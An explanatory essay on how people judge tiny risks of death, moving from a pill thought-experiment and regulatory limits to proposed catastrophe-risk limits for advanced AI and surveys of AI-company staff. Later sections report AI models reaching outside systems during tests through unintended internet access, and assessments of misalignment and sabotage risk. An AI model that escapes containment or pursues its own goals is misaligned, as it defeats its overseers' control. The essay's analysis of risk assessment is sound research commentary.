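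The researchers repeated the question in 2009, and 77 of 120 people refused. Of the 120, 57 had also answered in 1998, and 15 of those had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had a child since then. One wrote that they had two children and did not want to add any risk, however tiny, that might hurt them. Another was married with twins and wanted nothing more.

Participants also rated how strongly various factors had influenced them, from 0 to 5. Their opinion about this type of question had the highest average rating (2.15), followed by how they perceived the probability (2.01) and their family situation (1.83). Seventeen people rated every factor 0.

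The same people presumably took larger risks when they travelled to work. Road accidents in France killed more than 8,000 people in 1998, out of a population of about 60 million, so the average resident's daily risk of dying in traffic was more than 350 times the risk from the pill. One participant switched from no to yes for this reason, writing "I take much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward".

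The offer was hypothetical, and people may behave differently when the money and poison are real. Chanel and Chichilnisky think their colleagues had every reason to answer seriously, and cite a review of 74 experiments in which larger payments usually made no difference to average performance. Still, their colleagues were refusing an imaginary pill, while the traffic figure comes from what people actually do.

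In the standard theory of choice under risk, an option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed that, according to the theory, they should then accept some very small chance of death to get five cents instead of two. He granted that this might sound outrageous at first.

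Chichilnisky has proposed a theory that allows people to refuse. It adds a term for extreme outcomes, which keeps its weight however improbable those outcomes are. When there are only a few options, the rule is roughly

λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × utility of the worst outcome,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Taking the pill has a terrible worst outcome, so this could justify turning down a great deal of money.

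But someone who refuses the pill could still die on the way home. Death is then the worst outcome of both options, so the second term is the same for each, and expected utility favours taking the pill. In this simple form, the rule explains the refusals only if people think of refusing as completely safe. An experiment with much smaller stakes suggests that they may well do so.

### Fear and small numbers

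Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, gave 519 people between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth ten cents per thousand. In one version, people chose between a safe gamble and one with a larger prize but about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. A small majority chose the safe gamble. In the other version, the chance of losing everything was 1 in 10,000 for the cautious option and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one, and a clear majority chose the riskier one.

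The researchers had set the prizes so that, in both versions, the better choice on average depended in the same way on how many points someone had, and on nothing else. Yet people's choices hardly varied with their points. They seem to have noticed whether an option carried any risk, but when both did, to have ignored the fifteenfold difference in risk and gone for the prize. A second experiment made the losses ten times as likely, so that the cautious option was much better for everyone. People facing a single choice between two risky options still leaned towards the riskier one.

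Losing "everything" meant losing at most 70 cents, which is far less serious than dying. But the pattern fits both the pill and the commute. Refusing the pill feels risk-free, so the pill's one-in-a-billion risk stands out. People choose the most convenient way to get to work because every option carries some risk.

Strong emotion can also make people neglect probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes a study in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people facing a 99% chance offered 18 times as much as people facing a 1% chance, which is much closer to the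 99-fold difference in probability.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser then asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only the word "cancer", and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The medians were the same at both law schools in the study. The last column shows the value of a statistical life that each answer would imply, assuming the cancer is fatal.

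| Description | Risk removed | Median payment | Implied value of a statistical life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| Plain | 1 in a million | $25 | $25 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in a million | $200 | $200 million |

The samples were too small for firm conclusions, and the higher payment for the smaller risk is probably due to chance. But even with the plain description, the implied value of a life depended on which risk the students saw. Anyone inferring that value from a survey therefore has to consider carefully which probability to use.

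Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research in which people became more concerned about an improbable risk after a discussion made up mostly of trustworthy reassurance, probably because the discussion helped them picture it. An imaginary pill that kills you is also easy to picture, which may explain the refusals. A researcher could test this by describing the same risk blandly, say as a thousandth of a micromort, and seeing whether more people accept it.

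People can make fairly good decisions about the risk of ruin under calmer conditions. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe lottery gave a 50% chance of winning a penny. The risky one usually gave a 50% chance of winning ten pence, but 5% of the time it caused "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more.

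In one version, players kept what they had earned before extinction. The best strategy is to play safe for the first 56 rounds and take risks in the last 44. A risky choice earns 4.25p more on average than a safe one but carries a 5% chance of extinction, so it is worth taking once the remaining rounds are worth less than 85p. Players did take more risks towards the end, but were too cautious overall. About 23% survived all 100 rounds, compared with 10% under the best strategy. In the other version, extinction also wiped out past earnings, and players came very close to the best strategy, although calculating it exactly takes a computer. People can learn about a 5% risk from a few dozen rounds of play, but not about a one-in-a-billion risk.

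Confusion among tiny probabilities cannot fully explain why people refuse the offer. At $13 million per statistical life, turning down €152,450 makes sense only if the chance of death is above roughly 1%. A person who treated one in a billion as if it were 1 in 10,000 would want about $1,300 for taking the pill, and so should still have gladly accepted.

### Morals and distrust

Some people may have refused because they won't trade their life for money at any price, or think a parent shouldn't, as the comments about children suggest. But three participants said the amount wasn't big enough, and another would have accepted if close to absolute poverty, so not everyone who refused objected to the trade itself. A moral rule against taking a tiny risk for gain would also forbid driving one's children to the cinema, which many parents do, unless the rule applies only when someone states the price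 and the risk explicitly.

People also object more to risks that others impose on them. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, cites a finding that, for the same benefit, the public apparently wants imposed risks to be 1,000 times smaller than chosen ones. That would raise the price of a micromort from $13 to $13,000. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study in which people felt far more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by the same risk from radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. The change of source affected them almost as much as making the risk 4,000 times larger. These findings can't explain why people refused the pill, which they were free to decline, but they matter for reactors and colliders.

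The remaining explanation is distrust of the stated number. Suppose someone offers you money to take a one-in-a-billion risk, and you have a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the true risk is one in a thousand. As in Ord and colleagues' example of a flawed safety report, the overall risk is then about one in a million, so the fair price rises from one cent to about $13. Turning down $10 would look absurd to someone who knew only the official figure, but it is consistent with how workers and drivers value their lives.

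This much suspicion wouldn't justify turning down €152,450. You would need to think there was about a 2% chance that the pill was more likely than not to kill you. Even 2% might be too low if a stranger really offered a fortune to anyone who swallowed an unexplained pill. The e-mail asked people to take the odds as given, but some may have answered as they would have answered a real offer. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest instead that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made "tiny" probabilities seem less tiny to people who answered in 2009.

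So some of the refusals may be consistent, but the experiment can't show how many. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people what they thought the real chance of dying was.

### Too small to consider, too large to bear

Regulators often treat some risks as too small to act on. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defines a *de minimis* risk as one so small that people may legitimately ignore it when making a decision, and notes that the idea is hard to fit into decision theory, where every probability counts. Most of the limits for what counts as *de minimis* have come from officials and scientists. Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson instead asked a total of 1,350 laypeople in two surveys.

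One group considered a hypothetical consumer product that might cause a rare, rapidly fatal disease. They filled in "1 in __" to show what lifetime risk would be too small to spend a moment thinking about, and what risk would be so large that they would object on ethical grounds to ever facing it. Another group answered similar questions about the yearly cost per person of safety regulations.

| | Too small to consider | Too large to bear |
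| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime risk of death | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 570 |
| Cost per year | $25 | $775 |

These are typical answers, and individuals differed widely. The lower limit for risk is close to the one in a million that regulators often use. It is also about 1,300 times the risk from the pill, which most of the economists wouldn't take for a fortune. The comparison is imperfect because the consumer product had some benefit and the question offered no payment. But people think about dying when asked to swallow a pill, rather than about numbers as they do when asked to name a negligible risk.

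Finkel and Johnson use the limits to criticise ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a rule would free 1,000 people from a 1 in 100 risk of death and cost 100 million people $1 each. It would save ten lives on average, at $10 million per life, so an agency that valued a statistical life at $9 million would reject it. Yet the cost to each person is trivial by the public's own standard, and the risk to each of the 1,000 is intolerable. Finkel and Johnson would give the intolerable risk much more weight.

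Shrader-Frechette admires the project but doubts that the respondents were numerate enough for it. In the risk survey, 30% of people got none of four elementary probability questions right, and another 43% got only one or two. The "1 in __" answer format adds to this concern, because college graduates who used a similar format after seeing examples of rare events put human extinction at 1 in 15 million. Shrader-Frechette also objects that respondents had to assume scientists could measure the risk exactly, although they have never tested most chemicals in use.

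Small risks also add up. The survey reminded people of this but did not say how many such risks they face. According to Shrader-Frechette, the median number of toxic chemicals in an American's body is about 1,800. If each carried a lifetime risk of 1 in 770,000, and the risks were additive, the total would be about 1 in 430, which is higher than the 1 in 570 that people called intolerable. A limit for each product therefore protects people only if someone also keeps track of the total.

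### Risks to everyone

A risk that is negligible for one person can be serious when everyone shares it. Kent used this point against the safety case for the Brookhaven collider. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of destroying the Earth still allowed 120 expected deaths. Kent considered the risk negligible only if expected deaths were well below one, which means a probability well below 1.6 in ten billion.

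Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with British policy on radiation. The national radiation board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five as a round figure, the policy tolerates

0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005

expected deaths a year. Dividing by six billion gives a limit of just under 10⁻¹⁵ a year for killing everyone, or one in a million billion. Kent argued that the limit should really be lower still, because people usually dislike one huge loss more than many small ones with the same expected total.

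That calculation counts only people alive now. Kent roughly estimated the number of future lives by supposing that ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are alive at once. Counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent acknowledged that it is controversial to count people who may never exist as losing anything.

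One objection is that these limits ignore benefits, and a large enough benefit can justify a risk that isn't negligible. Kent accepted this as a reason why 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict. But he thought it did not justify accepting the 2 in 100 million, since the government would not have approved the collider, despite its benefits, if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Anyone relying on the benefits would also have to say openly that the risk was worth taking, whereas Brookhaven's defenders had said that it was negligible.

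Others argued that limits this strict would halt progress and make life unliveable. Kent replied that nobody had shown this, and that more research beforehand could almost certainly have put much tighter bounds on the collider's risk. If the policy proved impossible to apply consistently, people could reconsider it then.

Some physicists and officials preferred to compare the collider's risk with natural ones. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Under what Kent calls the asteroid test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural one, which he puts at roughly one in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that although everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't be excused because natural deaths far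 outnumbered the ones it caused. He also pointed out that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so we may not have to accept even the natural risk.

Kent is right that one danger doesn't justify another. His figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is less secure, because it depends on which existing policy one chooses to match. The same radiation board also had an absolute limit of one in 100,000 a year, which would give a figure ten times higher, and governments tolerate far more expected deaths from traffic than from nuclear waste. No safety argument could show that a risk is as low as 10⁻¹⁵ once we allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. If that chance were one in a thousand, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be below one in a trillion. In practice, the limit would forbid any experiment with a credible route to global disaster. That may be sensible, but one could defend it without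 the calculation.

### Limits for advanced AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit for AI by comparing it with nuclear power. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He said present AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

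Russell's claim would be right only if the current risk were about one in a thousand a year, or roughly 10% over a century. The same article reports that the heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%. If they meant over the next ten years, the systems would exceed the limit by at least ten times as much as Russell said.

The table compares Russell's proposal with Kent's and with two existing limits cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

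| Who set or proposed it | Event | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation regulator | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, presumably per year |
| Kent | Human extinction | Well below 1 in a million billion per year |

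The aviation limit and the stricter end of Russell's range are both one in a billion, but they allow very different amounts of harm. The aviation limit allows one expected death in five million hours of flying for an airliner carrying 200 people, while Russell's limit allows eight expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Russell's limit is therefore lax by Kent's standard, but far stricter than anything an AI company has promised.

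Companies that develop advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds. They commit to extra precautions if tests show that a model can do a specified thing, such as give substantial help with a cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences they face. These thresholds don't include a probability, so nobody can compare them with the limits for aircraft or reactors.

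*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on how well it set a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining the word, and had no criterion for the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. The evaluators wanted it to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. They added that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

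Many companies also measure marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds to a baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But AI companies choose different baselines, and some use their competitors' latest models. If companies allowed each release to be 10% riskier than the best model already available, the risk could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases without any company breaking its own rule.

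The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then shifted them as competition increased. The precautions that AI executives agreed on at the White House in autumn 2026 are voluntary. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) lists internal controls, outside audits and broader board oversight, but no maximum probability of disaster. The article describes extinction as very unlikely and still calls the agreement a useful start.

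Revealed preference is little help in setting a limit on acceptable risk here. Company leaders who put the risk at 10–25% and carry on, and staff who state high risks and stay in their jobs, may believe that someone else would build the systems anyway. The public hasn't made a choice from which anyone could infer how much risk it would accept.

Economists have therefore tried to work out what people ought to accept. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), ask what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. For example, AI-designed medicines might cut someone's chance of dying in the next decade from 5% to 4%. If that person cared only about their own survival, they should accept up to about a 1% chance of extinction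 from AI.

That is a million times Russell's looser figure, if we ignore the difference in period. The gap arises because the selfish calculation leaves out future generations and treats the deaths of eight billion people together as no worse than eight billion separate deaths. It also assumes that the person taking the risk gets the benefit. But a healthy 20-year-old who stands to gain little from new medicines would face the same chance of extinction as everyone else, without having agreed to it.

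Even a selfish calculation can justify spending a lot on safety. Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death by a $10 million value of a statistical life and gets $100,000 a person, more than a year of US output per head. The right amount also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, but across a range of assumptions, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year would usually be worthwhile. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount. Applying the $10 million value to a 1% risk is questionable, because economists derive it from much smaller risks.

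A numerical limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the available estimates of extinction, and neither a forecasting panel nor a chain of conditional probabilities could show that the risk is below one in a billion. A government that adopted Russell's limit and put the burden of proof on developers would for now ban the most advanced systems. A government that wanted a limit developers could meet might start with smaller failures that happen often enough to build up a record, such as a model getting out of a test environment. Aircraft makers can likewise test an engine or a valve many times before they estimate the chance of losing the whole plane. With AI, however, nobody yet knows whether the list of routes to disaster is complete, a problem Murray and colleagues also met in their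 models of cyberattacks.

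## How AI developers' staff have been asked about risk

People who work for AI developers have evidence that forecasters and regulators lack. They use new models before anyone else, see what goes wrong in training, and hear what their managers say in private. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff were already using it heavily for coding and generating data.

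Staff can also miss things that happen in their own company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models got into other people's computer systems during tests because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until a similar incident at OpenAI prompted a review.

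Staff's answers may also be biased. Someone whose salary and shares depend on a company has a reason to believe that its work is safe, and so does someone who is loyal to colleagues there. A person who wants stricter laws may give a high number to get attention or a low one to sound sensible. One participant in a 2020 survey of AI safety researchers later recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities that might make the field seem weird, but gave them anyway.

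Who joins and who leaves may matter more than any of this. Some people join a company because they fear AI and want to make it safer, while others with the same fear refuse to work for any developer. Resignations also change the average estimate among those who stay. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 staff put the risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 2%, for a mean of 11.6%. If 10 of those 20 leave, the mean falls to 7.3%, although nobody has changed their mind.

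### Posts, letters and testimonies

The least systematic evidence comes from staff who speak up on their own. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

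Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, an estimate that caused an argument about marketing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one.

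Coxon gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with 1% or 50%. Hubinger's figure has no upper end, so it might mean 11% or 60%. In a follow-up, Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because someone can think that today's models have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and that their successors have a one in ten chance.

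According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If this is true, it might be because senior people know more, or because many of them joined early, when worry about AI was a main reason to join. Marks gave no counts, so outsiders can't check the pattern or explain it.

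By July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. That is far more people than any survey of staff has reached. But a signature doesn't show how high the signer thinks the risk is, since someone who puts it at 1% might still think the request sensible. Nobody knows, either, how many colleagues saw the letter and chose not to sign.

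Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video testimonies by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the project as an attempt by people worried about AI to address the public directly. Because the project set out to present worried people, the videos can't show how common the worry is. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more, and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI gave no number, and said nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

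The testimonies are more useful as evidence about working conditions. Participants said AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had become more siloed and its direction harder to influence. If these descriptions are accurate, ambitious staff have a reason to play down their concerns at work, and individual employees see only part of what their company is doing.

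### Surveys in 2021 and 2023

In May 2021 a researcher sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research and funding organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four answered, and readers of the survey can at least ask who didn't. The median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

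Those figures are not probabilities of extinction. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe a wonderful future that could have been better still. Answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, and some of that spread must come from respondents reading the question differently.

It is also unclear whose views these were. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, and 17 named no employer. At OpenAI, a contact posted the questions in a channel with 85 members and asked only those who worked on the subject to reply, so the number of people invited is partly a guess. Respondents may have known that the organiser considered the risk high, which could have affected who answered and what they said.

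In April 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture surveyed its staff and got 23 responses. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI getting out of control was 70%, and 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse. Neither question had a time limit. AI Impacts surveyed researchers the same year and got a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. People who already thought the danger was extreme were probably much more likely to work at Conjecture. Inside knowledge can't explain much of the difference between the surveys, because Conjecture was a small company that didn't build the leading models.

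### Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic asked its staff a narrower question and used the answers in a safety decision. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic's policy called for a written case that the risks were acceptable. The company had used automated tests to show that its models were below this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast.

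The tests could therefore no longer rule anything out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. The staff said whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). The organisers included people in infrastructure and maintenance because the heaviest users of AI might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate.

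Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

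That count was wrong because one of the five never directly answered the question again, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one gave no clear answer.

The staff's median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity, with individual estimates ranging from a 30% to a 700% gain. Several thought it had enough raw power for entry-level work and had sometimes finished a week's task in under a day with some human help. But they found that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to change plans when it learned something new, and lacked taste. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it called the argument for this more tenuous than for any earlier model and wrote the extra safety case anyway.

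### What sixteen answers can establish

Suppose that all 16 people had clearly answered no, and that they were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff. If a share *p* of the staff would have answered yes, the chance of picking 16 people who all say no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 17%:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05.

Even if all 16 staff had clearly said no, up to about 17% of such staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, Anthropic would have needed about 300 clear answers, all of them no. In the first answers, five of the 16 said yes, which is consistent with anywhere from 11% to 59% of such staff saying yes. The real uncertainty is larger because the sample wasn't random.

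The 17% is the share of people who held a particular opinion, not the probability that the model could replace a researcher, let alone the probability of a catastrophe. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought replacement was impossible would have ticked the same box as someone who gave it a 49% chance. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16.

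Replacing a junior researcher would lead to disaster only if it sped up research a great deal and the faster research then led to something catastrophic that nobody prevented. Nobody asked the staff about these later steps, but Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence when it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". If "very low" meant one in a million, and the survey showed only that replacing a junior researcher had a probability below 50%, the later steps together would need a probability below two in a million.

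### METR's review

In May 2026, METR published a review of this part of Anthropic's argument. METR considered the width of the lowest answer category a significant flaw, because the answers alone were consistent with any probability from 0% to 50%.

It also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The form's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who answered yes was contradicting the form's stated expectation.

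The follow-up had a similar problem, because Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk and so could correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the 11 who answered no may have been imagining a harder threshold than the company's, but nobody checked. METR also worried that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, so it rated this a minor issue, as it did the wording and the small sample.

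More fundamentally, staff may not be able to judge such things at all. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

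The developers used tools from early 2025, and better ones may well speed up the same people now. But they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's staff faced a harder question, about what a new model might do after three months of improvements that nobody had made yet. One trial can't show that people always err in the direction the developers did, but if Anthropic's staff did too, they overrated the model, and the case for a low rating is stronger than it looks.

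METR also questioned the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed that models would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this likely but wanted evidence for it. It also pointed out that AI could create risks well before it replaced every researcher. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress might still speed up enormously. METR assessed five main claims and marked only one "uncertain", the claim that a lack of full automation is enough to make the risk low.

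METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Outsiders could test Opus 4.6 for themselves, which they can't do with a model that a company keeps internal.

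Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, and because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review entirely as well as remove sensitive information. It removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR also published its original review, including the complaint that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, so the veto evidently didn't suppress serious criticism in this case. Readers still can't know whether it made the reviewers phrase things more cautiously. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

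The three months in the survey question have passed, but they didn't provide a clean test. After only two months, in April, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and so had less reason to keep improving the scaffolding around Opus 4.6. It also surveyed 18 staff about the new model, and one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, which quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Two of the 16 had initially said the same about Opus 4.6. The count fell from two to one even though the new model was much stronger, so it is too noisy to track progress.

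### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic summarises its view of each risk in a few words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at the company (2025) rated the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four kinds of risk, and the company raised two of those ratings in August.

| When | Risk that Anthropic assessed | Rating |
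| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Harmful actions by misaligned models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low |

The wording had begun to change before August. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the risk from misalignment "very low" but added that it was higher than for earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, has a similar phrase, but Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's best models, so it isn't a good guide to the overall trend.

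In August, Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to the recent cybersecurity incidents. It also said it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument still led to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less sure of the argument. Anthropic gave the same reason, "increased uncertainty", in the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

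This is the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend for an argument that might be wrong, but expressed in words instead of numbers. The correction is in the right direction, but a reader can't judge whether its size is right, because going from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or grown a thousandfold.

The February summary gives the ratings but not the probabilities they stand for. It uses "catastrophic" to refer to threats to humanity's existence or to the basic stability of global systems. Elsewhere, the company gives priority to sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely than it would otherwise be. It doesn't give the baseline probability, so readers can't calculate the absolute increase.

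The August report includes a formula for misalignment, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains. For each type of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The formula resembles the dam engineers' chains of probabilities, but its values are given in words instead of numbers. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the probability is high, because the company has seen examples, while the expected harm and the unprevented share are both low. The product would be about a hundredth of a catastrophe if each "low" meant a tenth, and about a millionth if each meant a thousandth.

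The company's wording also depends on which threshold it has in mind. In February it wrote in the system card that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" where it was difficult to rule out that the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. In the summary of that month's risk report, it said the model was far from being able to fully automate research in key fields. Both can be true, because fully automating research takes more than doing the work of junior staff. But someone who read only the summary would have little idea how close the first judgement had been.

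Even precise numbers would have depended on the accuracy of the facts behind them. In February Anthropic listed real-time filters among its main protections against the misuse of its stronger models for biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters switched off.

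OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on capability thresholds, which don't include a probability. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR states that the published version leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

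### Does staying in the job show that someone accepts the risk?

In the resignation post, Coxon asked why people who think AI might kill everyone keep building it, and gave a different answer for each company. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, according to Coxon, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must get there first. In February, Anthropic argued that its work passes a cost-benefit test, partly because being a leading developer lets it show that safer practices are workable and tell the world what AI can do.

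Economists can use wages to infer how willing workers are to accept a risk because someone who quits a dangerous job, such as mining, escapes the danger. But an AI researcher who resigns is still as likely to die in a catastrophe caused by AI, except for whatever difference their own work made. Their decision to stay is therefore not direct evidence of how large they think the total risk is.

Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and that their own work adds one in a million to that chance. Resigning would reduce their own risk of death by that amount, which is worth $13 at the value usually placed on small risks of death. Almost any salary would make up for that. A researcher who cared only about their own survival and income would make the same choice whether they thought the total risk was 0.01% or 50%.

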